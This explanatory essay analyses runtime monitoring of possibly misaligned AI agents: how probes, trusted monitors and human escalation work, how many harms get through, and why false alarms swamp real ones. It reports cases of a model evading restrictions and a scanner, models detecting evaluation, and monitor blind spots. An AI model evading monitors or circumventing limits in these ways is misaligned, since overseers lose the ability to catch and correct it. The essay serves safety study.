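# Runtime monitoring of possibly misaligned AI: detection without repair

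## What does runtime monitoring do, and what does it leave unchanged?

Runtime monitoring means checking what an AI model does while it is in use. A second system reads the model's actions, written reasoning or internal activity, and if something seems wrong, it blocks the action, halts the work or alerts a person. Developers use monitoring partly because they cannot rule out that a model is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals they did not intend. Monitoring does not change the model. How much safety it can provide without repairing the model is an open question, and the answer depends on how often the monitor errs, how many cases people can check and what they do next.

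The question matters most for agents, which are language models connected to tools so that they can run commands, edit files, search the web or send messages. An agent works in a loop in which the model writes an action, the surrounding software carries it out and returns the result as text, and the model writes the next action. With some recent models, the loop runs for hours or days without anyone reading along. A person can read a chatbot's answer before deciding whether to act on it, but an agent may have deleted a file before anyone looks at what it did.

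A developer can be unsure of its own model's aims because nobody writes them in. Training adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The developer sees the model's behaviour, but several different aims can produce the same behaviour in training and different behaviour later. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) lists reward hacking as a danger, in which a model finds ways to earn high rewards without achieving what its trainers wanted. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, point out that training a system to win human approval can teach it harmful, often subtle habits, such as telling users what they want to hear.

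Testing before release reduces the doubt but does not remove it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. During limited internal use, staff saw unwanted behaviour that the existing tests had not captured, and the company paused access. In one evaluation, the model was instructed to post its results only to an internal chat channel, but the public benchmark's instructions for participants were to submit results to a public site. The model followed the benchmark's instructions and, after about an hour, found a way past the restrictions that should have stopped it. It may have given too much weight to the wrong instruction, or it may disregard limits whenever they keep it from finishing a task. The record is compatible with either explanation, and the two call for different remedies.

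Another difficulty with tests is that some models can detect when somebody is evaluating them, as Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) note in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). This raises the suspicion that these models act differently in ordinary use. Concern about misalignment also comes from inside AI companies. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the journalist Alex Heath that the company's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment", as quoted by the blogger thezvi. The phrase could cover anything from carelessness with instructions to something much worse.

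### The path of a suspect action

Suppose an agent is fixing a failing test in a company's software, and at its fortieth step it writes a command that would open another team's password file. The software around the model holds the command and sends it to a monitor, along with the task and the thirty-nine earlier steps. The monitor rates how suspicious the command looks on a scale from 0 to 1 and gives it 0.82. The developer has set the threshold at 0.7. If the score had been lower than that, the command would have run and probably nobody would have looked at it again. Because the score is above the threshold, the monitor flags the command.

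The developer sets the threshold. A lower threshold catches more harmful actions but also interrupts more harmless ones, and how favorable that tradeoff is depends on the monitor's error rates.

The score can come from different kinds of monitor. A trusted monitor is a model, usually a weaker one, that rates another model's actions and that the developer judges unlikely to work against it. The drawback is that a weaker model may not understand everything a stronger one is doing. A probe is a small classifier that looks for signs of a given behaviour in a model's internal activity, the numbers the model computes as it produces each word. Probes need so little computation that they can run all the time. OpenAI calls them activation classifiers and runs them on every token (a word or piece of a word) that the models under its new monitoring system produce.

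Once the command is over the threshold, the software can block it, so that the model receives an error message instead of the passwords. It can also resample, which means discarding the first answer and asking the model for its next action again. A model's answers vary, so the second may be harmless. Suppose the second answer tries to open the same file and scores 0.78. The software then escalates the case to a more thorough reviewer, and eventually to a person, who reads the session from the start. If she finds that the agent had an innocent reason to open the file, such as needing the test's settings, which the other team might keep there, she lets the command run. Otherwise, she keeps the block or ends the session.

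Real systems put more stages between the first score and the person. In the system OpenAI described in August 2026, probes flag suspicious activity for automated investigators, which use more computing power and examine the agent's tool actions, any available reasoning and the full sequence of activity. They look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. The most serious alerts page the safety, security and research teams, who must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This arrangement saves computing power because only the probes run on everything, and the more demanding checks run only on what has been flagged. Even so, OpenAI puts the overhead at roughly 20% of the computing power that the monitored models use. Unlike the imaginary monitor above, such a system may raise an alarm after the action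 has already run, in which case it can only stop the agent's later actions.

A monitor's effectiveness also depends on how much of the session it scores at once. Many safety checks for AI assistants look at one action at a time. OpenAI found that this was no longer enough for its long-running model, because every step could look acceptable while the sequence led to an outcome no one would have approved. Its newer monitor therefore reviews the whole session as it unfolds. When the monitor detects signs that the model is bypassing a constraint, it can pause the work and alert the user, who can let the model continue if the alarm was false.

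### What a block leaves in place

Blocking a command does not change the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds. The block only adds a message to the session that the command failed.

In one incident, the same long-running model was working on a problem when it came across signs that other systems had already submitted successful solutions. Those solutions were private, but the model tried to access them. A scanner blocked the attempt, and the model tried again in a form meant to evade the scanner. According to OpenAI, the model stated this purpose both in its comments to the user and in its reasoning.

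The block stopped the model's first attempt to get other systems' solutions, but it didn't change whatever led the model to try. If anything, the model was better placed afterwards, because the failure gave it evidence of what was blocked.

A block sometimes changes what a model does next, but how the model responds depends on tendencies it brings to the session. OpenAI's earlier models would stop and return to the user when they met the limits of a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment). One block is enough for a model that gives up, but if a model persists, the monitor has to catch every further attempt. When the session closes, the text about the failed command is normally lost, so the next session starts from the same weights without that warning.

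OpenAI's own trial of its new safeguards is consistent with this. The company replayed a small set of situations in which the model had earlier misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity, but the model was still producing misaligned actions. OpenAI gives no counts, and the model does not always take the same action in a replay, so the trial is weak evidence about rates. In *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, thezvi praised OpenAI for pausing and for publishing the details, and accepted the safeguards as one layer of defence. He objected that the underlying model will get round its instructions and restrictions, when it can, to complete the task.

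### Detection, repair and containment

OpenAI's August statement separates three safeguards. Monitoring detects concerning behaviour and allows the company to respond, alignment makes harmful or unauthorised actions less likely, and security measures limit what AI systems can access or affect. In general terms, these are detection, repair and containment, though alignment work begins long before anything has gone wrong. Repair is the part of alignment that comes afterwards, and it means changing the model so that it no longer tends to misbehave.

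If the developer repairs the agent, the agent stops trying to open the password file, whether or not it is monitored. If the developer contains the agent, the file is on a machine the agent cannot reach, so any attempt fails, regardless of why the agent made it. Monitoring changes neither the agent nor its access, so a developer that relies on it depends on the monitor detecting an attempt in time.

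A monitor that blocks a command resembles containment, because it limits what the model can affect. But the block depends on a judgement about that particular command, which may be wrong, while a missing network connection limits the model without any such judgement. In August OpenAI was also adding containment measures, including stronger isolation for software that runs model-written code and network controls meant to hold even if one component failed. Containment can fail too, as it did when the long-running model got past its restrictions, which is a reason for having all three.

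When a developer applies monitoring and repair together, it is hard to tell which one worked. OpenAI found that its models got worse at remembering instructions as sessions lengthened, so it repaired its long-running model by training it to remember them, and reports that the model then stayed aligned for longer. It added the session-wide monitor as part of the same overhaul. Several weeks after restoring limited access, OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention of its safeguards, but this doesn't show how the model would have behaved with the new monitor and no repair.

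### Where NIST places it

"Monitoring" has a much broader meaning in the standards literature. Rao and colleagues use it for any measurement of an AI system that is at least partly in operation. They held three workshops in 2025 with more than 250 participants in total, reviewed 87 papers, and sorted what they heard and read into six categories.

| Category | What it checks | A difficulty that practitioners or researchers report |
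|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Noticing when performance slips |
| Operational | Whether service stays consistent across the infrastructure | Logs scattered over many machines |
| Human factors | Whether people get transparent, high-quality results | Knowing what users intend |
| Security | Whether attackers or misusers could exploit the system | Detecting deceptive behaviour |
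| Compliance | Whether the system keeps to laws, standards and rules | Following a changing body of policy |
| Large-scale impacts | Whether wide effects on people are good | Defining measures of benefit |

Rao and colleagues place monitoring for a misaligned model under security. Their sample questions include whether a model is prone to scheming (pursuing hidden aims while appearing cooperative) and whether it is trying to subvert its monitoring. These questions fit the category a little awkwardly, because they define security monitoring as concerning vulnerability to attack and misuse, which suggests an outside threat, whereas here the possible threat is the system itself. They acknowledge that the categories overlap, and an agent that opens the wrong team's passwords has arguably also failed on functionality and compliance.

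NIST's report covers only deployed systems, but OpenAI now requires its monitoring during training and evaluation as well when its more capable models use tools. Some of what a developer calls runtime monitoring therefore falls outside all six categories.

Workshop participants found it unclear what to do once a monitor had found an anomaly, a complaint that applies to every row of the table. Ziosi and colleagues make this problem central to their account of monitoring, which they say "primarily supports detection and escalation rather than direct risk reduction". Even if a monitor flags every harmful action, its worth depends on whether its signals reliably trigger a suitable intervention in time, such as a human review, an access restriction or a return to an earlier version of the system.

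They also borrow a ranking of safety measures from ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide to safety in standards. It puts inherently safe design first, then guards and protective devices, then information for users. The reasoning is that safety built into a product tends to last, whereas even a well-made guard can fail or be defeated. Monitoring is closer to a guard, since it works from outside the model. It also spares the developer the expense of retraining.

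The ranking comes from older industries and applies only partly to AI. Ziosi and colleagues report that methods for removing dangerous abilities from a model suppress them in most situations, but that a determined user can often bring them back. They also report that training on human feedback is only as good as the feedback. An engineer who removes the blade from a machine knows that it can no longer cut anyone, but a developer who retrains a model can't be sure that the danger is gone, and so still has reason to monitor the model.

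## Can detection reduce risk if the model is never repaired?

Suppose a developer suspects that its model is misaligned and has no reliable way to repair it. It can shelve the model, or it can put the model to work under a monitor. The argument for putting it to work has three premises:

1. When the model attempts something harmful, the attempt leaves signs that a monitor can read.
2. The monitor flags a share of these attempts.
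3. The response to a flag comes in time to stop the harm.

If all three are true, the model does less harm than it would unmonitored. The argument doesn't depend on why the model misbehaves. An agent may open another team's password file because it misread its task or because it is collecting passwords, and the monitor can flag the command in either case.

Any of the premises can be false. Opening a password file leaves a command in the log, but deliberately doing a piece of research slightly badly leaves only a mediocre result, which looks much like an honest failure. The monitor may not recognise the signs that do exist. And a correct flag is no use if the agent sends the passwords to an outside address before anyone reads it.

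A monitored model can do less harm than an unmonitored one and still do far too much, so we need a rough estimate of how many harmful attempts get past the monitoring.

### How many harms get through

Let N be the number of actions the model takes and b the base rate, the share of those actions that are harmful attempts. Let d be the monitor's recall, the share of harmful attempts that it flags, and let s be the chance that the response stops an attempt once the monitor has flagged it. Then:

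expected unstopped harms = N × b × (1 − d × s)

The expected number of attempts is N × b, and the chance that the developer detects and stops a given attempt is d × s.

*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed method for deciding whether to authorise an AI system, uses nearly the same expression but splits s into the chance that somebody intervenes in time and the chance that a timely intervention contains the failure. If the monitor flags 100 attempts, and responders reach 90 of them in time and contain 80 of those, s is 0.8. The split is useful because late interventions call for faster paging, while timely interventions that fail call for stronger powers to cut the model off. The developer has to estimate s from attempts that the monitor flags, which may be easier to stop than the average attempt if they are mostly slow and clumsy.

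If an agent performs a million actions and one in 100,000 is a harmful attempt, it makes ten harmful attempts. With a recall of 0.9, the monitor flags nine of them, and with s at 0.8, the response stops 7.2 of those nine. The other 2.8 get through: one that the monitor missed and 1.8 that it flagged but nobody stopped. These figures are invented, and recall is especially hard to measure, but we can use them to compare what different improvements would achieve.

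| Change | Expected unstopped harms | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| None (d = 0.9, s = 0.8) | 2.8 | 94% |
| Better monitor (d = 0.99) | 2.08 | 88% |
| Better response (s = 0.95) | 1.45 | 77% |
| Repair that cuts b tenfold | 0.28 | 24% |

The better monitor eliminates nine-tenths of the misses but reduces the total by only a quarter, because most of the harms that got through had already been flagged. Even a monitor that missed nothing would leave a total of 2.0. The better response reduces the total more because the response is the weaker part in this example. With a strong response and a poor monitor, improving the monitor would help more.

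Repair reduces every kind of attempt, including those the monitor would have missed, so it divides the total by ten. To get the same result from detection alone, the developer would have to stop 97.2% of all attempts, which means raising both d and s to about 0.986. But the example assumes a tenfold repair without showing that any existing method can achieve one. A developer can usually get a faster response by spending more money, but may not be able to get such a repair that way.

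### Carrying on or withdrawing the model

So far the calculation has assumed that the developer keeps using the model after each stopped attempt, which ignores the evidence that the attempt provides. If the developer instead withdraws the model the first time a harmful attempt is stopped, the only harms are those from earlier attempts that were not stopped.

Each attempt has a 72% chance (d × s) of ending the model's use. The expected number of unstopped harms before then is (1 − ds)/ds = 0.28/0.72, or about 0.39. There is a 72% chance of no harm, a 20% chance of exactly one, and an 8% chance of more.

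This expression contains neither N nor b, and it holds if the model stays in use long enough for the developer to stop an attempt at harm. A model that attempts harm once a year therefore does as much damage before its withdrawal as one that attempts it every hour, but takes longer to do it.

Withdrawing the model reduces the number of harms from 2.8 to 0.39 without a better monitor or any repair, but only because the developer uses the model less, for about 139,000 actions on average instead of a million. The harm per action is unchanged. If the developer replaces each withdrawn model with another that has the same base rate, it will withdraw about seven models over the million actions and still suffer 2.8 harms. Withdrawal therefore helps only if the developer switches to a better model, such as a repaired one or a safer older one, or does without.

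The expected number of harms also depends on what triggers withdrawal. It falls to 0.31 if the developer withdraws the model at the first flagged attempt, whether or not the response stopped it. A developer that waited for the first completed harm would expect 0.94 harms in this example, assuming that it learned of the harm. Srivastava suggests a more lenient scheme than withdrawal at the first flagged attempt, in which the organisation stops the system pending review after a serious completed harm, and fixes the fault and retests before extending use after repeated near misses. Srivastava offers these rules as illustrative defaults and has not validated them.

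All of this assumes that the people in charge believe the alarm. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that people will probably need evidence from a model's behaviour, in a form they can understand, to convince them that it is misaligned, and that even solid evidence of this kind may not be enough. On this view, a high reading from a probe would probably not persuade a company to give up a valuable model, though it might help investigators find behaviour that would. If managers dismiss the first two stopped attempts as flukes and withdraw the model at the third, the expected number of unstopped harms triples to about 1.2.

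### When the assumptions fail

The figures above are based on the assumptions that attempts are independent, the rates stay constant, and the developer can tolerate a single harm.

Independence fails if whatever hid one attempt from the monitor also hides the next. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the monitor recognises this model's way of misbehaving and flags every attempt, and a 10% chance that it recognises none of them. Average recall is still 0.9, and a developer that keeps using the model after alarms still expects 2.8 harms. But withdrawing the model after the first alarm now leaves about 1.2 expected harms instead of 0.39, because if the monitor recognises nothing, no alarm sounds, the model is never withdrawn and all ten attempts get through.

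The same problem affects a developer that hopes to raise recall from 0.9 to 0.99 by adding a second monitor as good as the first. The two monitors will both miss only 1% of attempts if their misses are independent, but the second adds nothing if it misses the same attempts as the first. Srivastava advises assuming only that the share both miss is between 0 and 10%, unless a test shows otherwise, since controls that share code, data or suppliers tend to fail together.

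Attempts can also arrive in bursts. A persistent model, such as OpenAI's long-running one, may make several within minutes of being blocked. A team that can handle ten alarms in a year may not be able to handle ten in an hour. Srivastava therefore separates expected loss from stressed loss, the loss in a severe but plausible scenario. A monitoring policy can reduce expected loss without reducing stressed loss if a single event causes more failures than the responders can handle.

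The assumption of constant rates is equally fragile, because recall falls to zero wherever the monitor isn't running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that classifiers meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping anyone build a biological weapon did not run on contractors' conversations for eleven months, until April 2026. Those classifiers guard against dangerous users, but a monitor for misalignment can have the same kind of gap. Before August 2026, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and did not cover every training run or other use in which models had tools. If the monitor in the example did not cover a fifth of the agent's activity, and attempts were spread evenly, the expected number of unstopped harms would rise from 2.8 to 4.2.

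Attempts also differ in how dangerous they are. Srivastava's version of the formula assumes that the attempts that get past the monitor are as likely to cause harm as attempts would be without a monitor. Suppose that nine out of ten attempts are so clumsy that they would have failed anyway, and the monitor flags exactly those nine. It then has a recall of 0.9 but prevents no harm. If the monitor is instead best at spotting the most dangerous attempts, the formula overstates the risk.

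In the most serious case, a single attempt is enough to cause a catastrophe. The relevant figure is then the chance that at least one attempt gets through, shown in the last column of the table, rather than the average number of harms. At the original settings this chance is 94%, and a monitor that missed nothing would lower it only to 86%. Withdrawing the model after the first stopped attempt lowers it to 28%. Some risk remains because the first attempt may succeed, and withdrawal would then come too late. To bring the chance of catastrophe below 1%, a developer that keeps using the model would have to stop 999 of every 1,000 attempts, while one that withdraws it after the first stopped attempt would have to stop 99 of every 100.

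Detection is much more promising against schemes that take many steps. If a model had to get five harmful actions past the monitor and the responders, each with a 28% chance of escape, it would succeed about once in 580 tries, provided the chances were independent. Anthropic (2025) made a similar distinction in its pilot risk report on Claude Opus 4, using evidence about the model's abilities and tendencies as well as monitoring data. The report was strongly reassuring about harm that requires long, reliable execution while evading detection, but less so about harm from one-off actions.

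If a model is very unlikely to attempt anything catastrophic, the overall risk may be small even when monitoring has a poor chance of stopping an attempt. A developer who makes this argument is relying mainly on attempts being rare, and needs evidence about the model's tendencies to support that. Srivastava also rejects the idea that a small expected loss can make a prohibited or irreversible harm acceptable. Even if one doesn't accept that position, monitoring by itself is best suited to harms that are small, repeated and reversible. Protection against a single catastrophic act has to come mostly from containment, or from a model that doesn't make the attempt.

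### Detection first or repair first?

Supporters of putting detection first can point out that it is available now and requires no theory of the model's aims. Lasting repair may not be available yet. Ziosi and colleagues list the durability of such changes among the problems that lack scientific consensus, and a company that must decide this month whether to let an agent edit its software cannot wait for one.

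Monitoring still requires some theory, because developers have to guess what a misaligned model would do in order to decide what the monitor should look for. A monitor built to detect data theft won't detect deliberately weak research. But making this guess is easier than explaining the model's aims, and developers can correct it as they discover new kinds of misbehaviour.

A common worry is that detection encourages developers to use models they know to be unsafe. In the example, monitoring removes 72% of the harm per action, so total harm rises if the developer feels safe enough to use the model more than about three and a half times as much as it would have without a monitor. If the developer would otherwise have shelved the model, all the harm that gets through is additional.

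The weight of the licence objection depends on what the developer would do without monitoring. Companies already use models whose aims they cannot verify, and if a company would go ahead anyway, the alternative to a monitored model is an unmonitored one. Ziosi and colleagues warn that repair can also mislead developers, because fragile or reversible changes to a model can create unjustified confidence and lead to poor release decisions. The danger of false comfort is therefore a reason to decide the conditions of use beforehand, not to prefer repair in general. Srivastava proposes that organisations set the tolerable failure rate before they run any test. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires a safety margin that allows for safeguards being circumvented or switched off. But Ziosi and colleagues find that developers often leave such margins out, so the objection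 still applies to current practice.

Another objection is that monitoring may become less effective as models improve, because the gap between a model and its weaker monitor may widen. Ziosi and colleagues also note that it is difficult to keep monitoring signals up to date while models and their users change together. While developing its model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It judged that these errors posed no significant risk with that model, but that the same rigour would be insufficient for more capable ones. It rated the overall risk as very low, though higher than for earlier models. The Next Web reports that by August 2026 the company had raised its rating of catastrophic risk from misalignment from very low to low.

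Defenders of detection can reply that monitors improve too. Anthropic reported that its monitoring had improved since its previous model, Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI expects that AI models will soon do most security work, including defence against other models, and that this will let its safeguards keep pace. I would not put much weight on this forecast, because strong models can serve as monitors only if they are trustworthy themselves. A developer that can't tell whether its best model is misaligned also can't tell whether to trust that model as a monitor.

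A developer may not be able to tell whether a repair has worked. Suppose the developer in the example retrains its model and correct flags fall from nine per million actions to about one. The retraining may have cut harmful attempts tenfold, in which case 0.28 harms now get through. Or the model may attempt harm as often as before, but in ways the monitor flags only a tenth as often, in which case 9.3 get through. The alarms would be the same in both cases. A real tenfold cut in attempts would be worth having even if it made the monitor useless, since one harm would get through instead of 2.8, but the developer needs evidence other than the alarms to know it has achieved this.

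Experience from deployment can provide part of that evidence. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4.6 was unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misaligned actions. It agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it found several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. METR added that it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. Such a record is evidence against misbehaviour that people would have noticed without looking for it, but much weaker evidence against hidden harm or misbehaviour that the model would attempt only if it had a good enough opportunity.

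OpenAI was similarly cautious in August 2026. Although it had expanded its monitoring, it kept its largest planned training run on hold while it used smaller runs to test its safeguards and gather more evidence that its models were aligned.

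## How accurate does a monitor have to be?

An estimate of unstopped harms counts only the harmful actions that the monitor misses. A monitor also flags some harmless actions, and each false alarm interrupts legitimate work and takes someone's time to review. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless actions that the monitor flags. Precision is the share of flagged actions that are harmful, or the probability that a given alarm is real.

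A low false-positive rate doesn't guarantee high precision. If nearly all of an agent's actions are harmless, a monitor that wrongly flags only a small share of them can still raise far more false alarms than there are harmful actions.

### How false alarms come to outnumber real ones

Suppose a model takes N actions and a share b of them are harmful. There are N × b harmful actions, and the monitor flags N × b × recall of them. There are N × (1 − b) harmless actions, and the monitor flags N × (1 − b) × false-positive rate of those. To get the precision, we divide the true flags by all the flags. N appears in every term, so it cancels:

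precision = b × recall / (b × recall + (1 − b) × false-positive rate)

The agent in the earlier example makes ten harmful attempts in a million actions. A monitor with a recall of 0.9 flags nine of those attempts in every row below, but the number of false flags varies greatly.

| False-positive rate | True flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | about 10,000 | 0.09% |
| 0.1% | 9 | about 1,000 | 0.9% |
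| 0.01% | 9 | about 100 | 8% |
| 0.0009% | 9 | about 9 | 50% |

If ten of a million actions are harmful, a monitor that catches nine of them and has a false-positive rate of 1% will be right in about 0.09% of its flags. Catching all ten would raise that share to just 0.10%. For half its flags to be right, the monitor that catches nine can flag only nine of the 999,990 harmless actions, a false-positive rate of about nine in a million.

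Axelsson made this point about computer intrusion detection in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). The fallacy is to judge an alarm by the detector's error rates alone and forget how rare real intrusions are. Harm doesn't have to be very rare for the base rate to matter. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of whether AI models can foresee misconduct, gives the example of 100 user queries, eight of them malicious. A detector that gets 90% of each kind right will flag about seven malicious queries and nine harmless ones, so only 44% of the queries it flags are malicious.

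The accuracy a monitor needs depends on what happens after a flag, and even a monitor with low precision can be useful. Suppose that stopping a harmful action saves $1 million and investigating a flag costs $20. At a precision of 0.09%, each flag is worth about $900 on average, so it would be worth investigating all ten thousand if there were enough people to do it. If every flag instead ended the agent's session and threw away a day's work, the same monitor would probably be unusable. A developer can tolerate many more false alarms if each one only starts an automatic second check than if each one pages an engineer.

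A second check also raises precision, because it starts from a higher base rate. The monitor in the top row flags about 10,000 actions, nine of them harmful, so the base rate for the next checker is about one in 1,100 instead of one in 100,000. If that checker also has a recall of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 1%, it passes on about eight real cases and 100 false ones. A third checker of the same quality would pass on about seven real cases and one false one. Three mediocre monitors in a row can therefore reach a precision of nearly 90%. OpenAI uses a broadly similar sequence of probes, automated investigators and people.

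Because all three checkers must now flag a case before anyone acts on it, overall recall falls from 0.9 to 0.73. If the response stops 80% of flagged attempts, the expected number of unstopped harms rises from 2.8 to 4.2. The calculation assumes that the checkers make their mistakes independently. If harmless actions tend to trigger all three for the same reason, the later checks remove far fewer false alarms.

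### Thresholds and AUROC

When a monitor scores actions, its recall and false-positive rate depend on the threshold for flagging them. Researchers often summarise performance across all thresholds with a single number, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots recall against the false-positive rate). The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

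AUROC does not depend on the base rate, which makes it convenient for comparing detectors but makes a high value easy to misread. An AUROC of 0.99 means that a harmful action gets a higher suspicion score than 99% of harmless ones on average. If one action in a million is harmful, about 10,000 harmless actions will, on average, score higher than the harmful one.

AUROC also averages over thresholds that nobody would use. Suppose one monitor scores nine out of ten harmful actions above every harmless action and scores the tenth at random. Its AUROC is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. A second monitor, which always ranks harmful actions just below the most suspicious-looking 5% of harmless ones, also has an AUROC of 0.95. With the first monitor, a developer can set a threshold that catches 90% of harmful actions with no false alarms, whereas the second catches nothing until it has raised 50,000 false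 alarms per million harmless actions. To choose between them, the developer needs to know each monitor's recall at a false-positive rate the developer can tolerate.

### What published detectors achieve

In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) study the gap between AUROC and precision. A hijacked agent follows instructions that an outsider has planted in something the agent reads, such as an email or a web page. Hijacking is a different problem from misalignment, but detecting it is similar, since the detectors read the record of an agent's actions and look for signs that it is pursuing the wrong goal.

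The researchers first audited eleven earlier evaluations. Attacks or other anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test cases, and no evaluation varied that share. A detector can have excellent precision on such a test simply because there are few harmless cases it could wrongly flag.

They then trained several simple detectors on AgentDrift, a set of 12,536 synthetic agent sessions generated by Llama 3.3 70B in five areas, including email, banking and coding. One detector, which combined the tools the agent had called with ten features of its behaviour, such as session length, had an AUROC of 0.879. At a threshold chosen to catch 80% of the attacks in the training data, it caught 77% of the attacked test sessions and flagged 19% of the harmless ones. If 2% of sessions are hijacked, these rates give a precision of 0.076, or about twelve false alarms for every real one. If 0.1% are hijacked,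 precision is 0.004, or one real alarm in 250.

Another detector, a small neural network that read the order of the tool calls, had an only slightly higher AUROC, 0.936. But its precision at 2% prevalence was three times as high, 0.238, because it flagged 4.5% of harmless sessions instead of 19%.

Precision also depended on the kind of harmless sessions in the test. The combined detector flagged 39% of the harmless sessions in AgentDrift that resemble attacks, but 12% of the ordinary ones. With 2% of sessions hijacked, its precision would be 0.117 if all the other sessions were ordinary and 0.039 if they all resembled attacks. A developer therefore can't take a false-positive rate from a test on everyday office tasks and apply it to an agent that administers servers, because its legitimate work probably includes handling passwords and deleting files.

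Abbasi and colleagues also tested AlignmentCheck, a prompt published by Meta that asks a language model whether each of an agent's actions serves the user's request. They ran it on AgentDojo, a set of recorded sessions by five commercial models. By AUROC, it worked about equally well with Llama 3.3 70B (0.930) and Claude Sonnet 5.5 (0.934) as the judge. But under the prompt's own rule for raising a flag, Llama flagged 17.3% of harmless sessions and Claude flagged 3.8%. At a 2% attack rate, the precision is 0.096 with Llama and 0.320 with Claude. On AgentDrift, Llama had the higher precision, 0.073 compared with 0.054 for Claude, so the AgentDojo result doesn't show that one judge is better in general.

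These figures describe a few simple detectors and one published prompt, not the best monitor a developer could build. The attack rates are assumed, the AgentDojo set contains only 392 harmless sessions, and no attacker adapted to the detectors. The detectors also scored each session after it had finished, which gave them more evidence than a monitor has when it must decide whether to block the next action.

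Much the same happens when the aim is to detect failures rather than attacks. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) looked for runs in which an agent had left its task unfinished without any error message. The agent, a Llama 3.1 8B model, handled simulated airline and retail customers. The detector measured how much a run's internal activity and text differed from those of successful runs, and checked whether any tool had returned an error.

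With the false-positive rate set at 10%, recall was 0.632. Precision on the test runs was 0.978, but 87% of those runs were failures. With the same error rates, precision would be 0.25 if 5% of runs failed and 0.06 if 1% failed. Halving the false-positive rate to 5% lowers recall to 0.576, but precision at a 1% failure rate is still only 0.10.

The study also shows why recall alone can't show how accurate a monitor is. The researchers asked another language model, Mistral Small 24B, to score how likely it was that each of 660 runs had failed. It gave the maximum score to 640 of them, including all 64 successes, so its recall was 97% but its false-positive rate was 100%.

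The main experiment in *PreAct-Bench* sets a harder task. The benchmark contains 1,000 paired sequences of actions, ethical and unethical, in areas such as law, politics and cybersecurity. The monitor sees only the steps before any openly unethical act and has to predict whether one is coming. The researchers calculated precision assuming that 8% of sequences are unethical. Their target was a precision of at least 70% with no more than 25% of the unethical sequences missed. None of the seven models in the main comparison met both requirements. GPT-5.4 had a precision of 100% but missed 31%. Gemma 3 27B missed only 14%, but its precision was 35%.

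The 8% is the approximate share of chatbot queries that are malicious, which the researchers acknowledge is only a stand-in for how often models misbehave. If misconduct occurred once in 100,000 cases instead, Gemma's error rates would imply that about one flag in 16,000 is correct. GPT-5-mini wrote all the sequences, which are only five to ten steps long.

The following table applies the precision formula to the other detectors at the same two base rates.

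| Detector | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision at 2% | Real flags at 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools and behaviour (Abbasi and colleagues) | 0.771 | 19.2% | 0.08 | 1 in 24,900 |
| Order of tool calls (Abbasi and colleagues) | 0.682 | 4.5% | 0.24 | 1 in 6,600 |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama, on AgentDojo | 0.900 | 17.3% | 0.10 | 1 in 19,200 |
| AlignmentCheck with Claude, on AgentDojo | 0.883 | 3.8% | 0.32 | 1 in 4,300 |
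| Silent failures (Naagarajan and Streif) | 0.632 | 10% | 0.11 | 1 in 15,800 |

In the example, a false-positive rate of nine in a million would make half the flags real. The lowest rate in the table, 3.8%, is about 4,000 times that. None of these detectors could be used alone to choose which of an agent's actions to alert a person about, though one might serve as the first of several checks.

### Errors per action and errors per session

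The detectors in the table judge whole sessions, while the agent in the example has a monitor that judges single actions. The two kinds of error rate are not interchangeable. If a monitor flags a share f of harmless actions, and its mistakes are independent, the chance that a harmless session of k actions contains at least one flag is:

1 − (1 − f)^k

Even a false-positive rate of 0.1% per action produces at least one false alarm in 9.5% of sessions that last 100 actions and in 63% of sessions that last 1,000.

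How much false alarms matter depends on what a flag does. If the software only blocks or rechecks the flagged action, the false alarm rate per action measures how much honest work the monitor disturbs. If a single flag halts the agent, the rate per session matters instead, because a monitor with an acceptable rate per action may stop most long jobs before they finish.

The base rate also depends on whether we count actions or sessions. Suppose the million actions make up 10,000 sessions of 100 actions each, and the ten harmful attempts fall in ten different sessions. The base rate is then a hundred times higher, at one session in 1,000 rather than one action in 100,000. If the monitor's mistakes are independent, the false-positive rate also rises nearly a hundredfold, from 0.1% of actions to 9.5% of sessions, so precision stays at about 0.9%.

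False flags tend to cluster, because whatever makes one harmless action look suspicious often continues through the session. Raghav (2026), in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, measured this with a probe on the open model Qwen3-32B, in tests where the harmful act was to reveal a secret. Raghav set the threshold to flag 5% of calls (single requests to the model) in harmless control sessions. In the test sessions where the model kept the secret, the probe flagged 5.5% of calls. Those sessions had a median of 23 scored calls, so if flags were independent and occurred at the 5% rate, about 69% of the sessions would have had at least one. The probe flagged at least one call in 59% of them (30 of 51).

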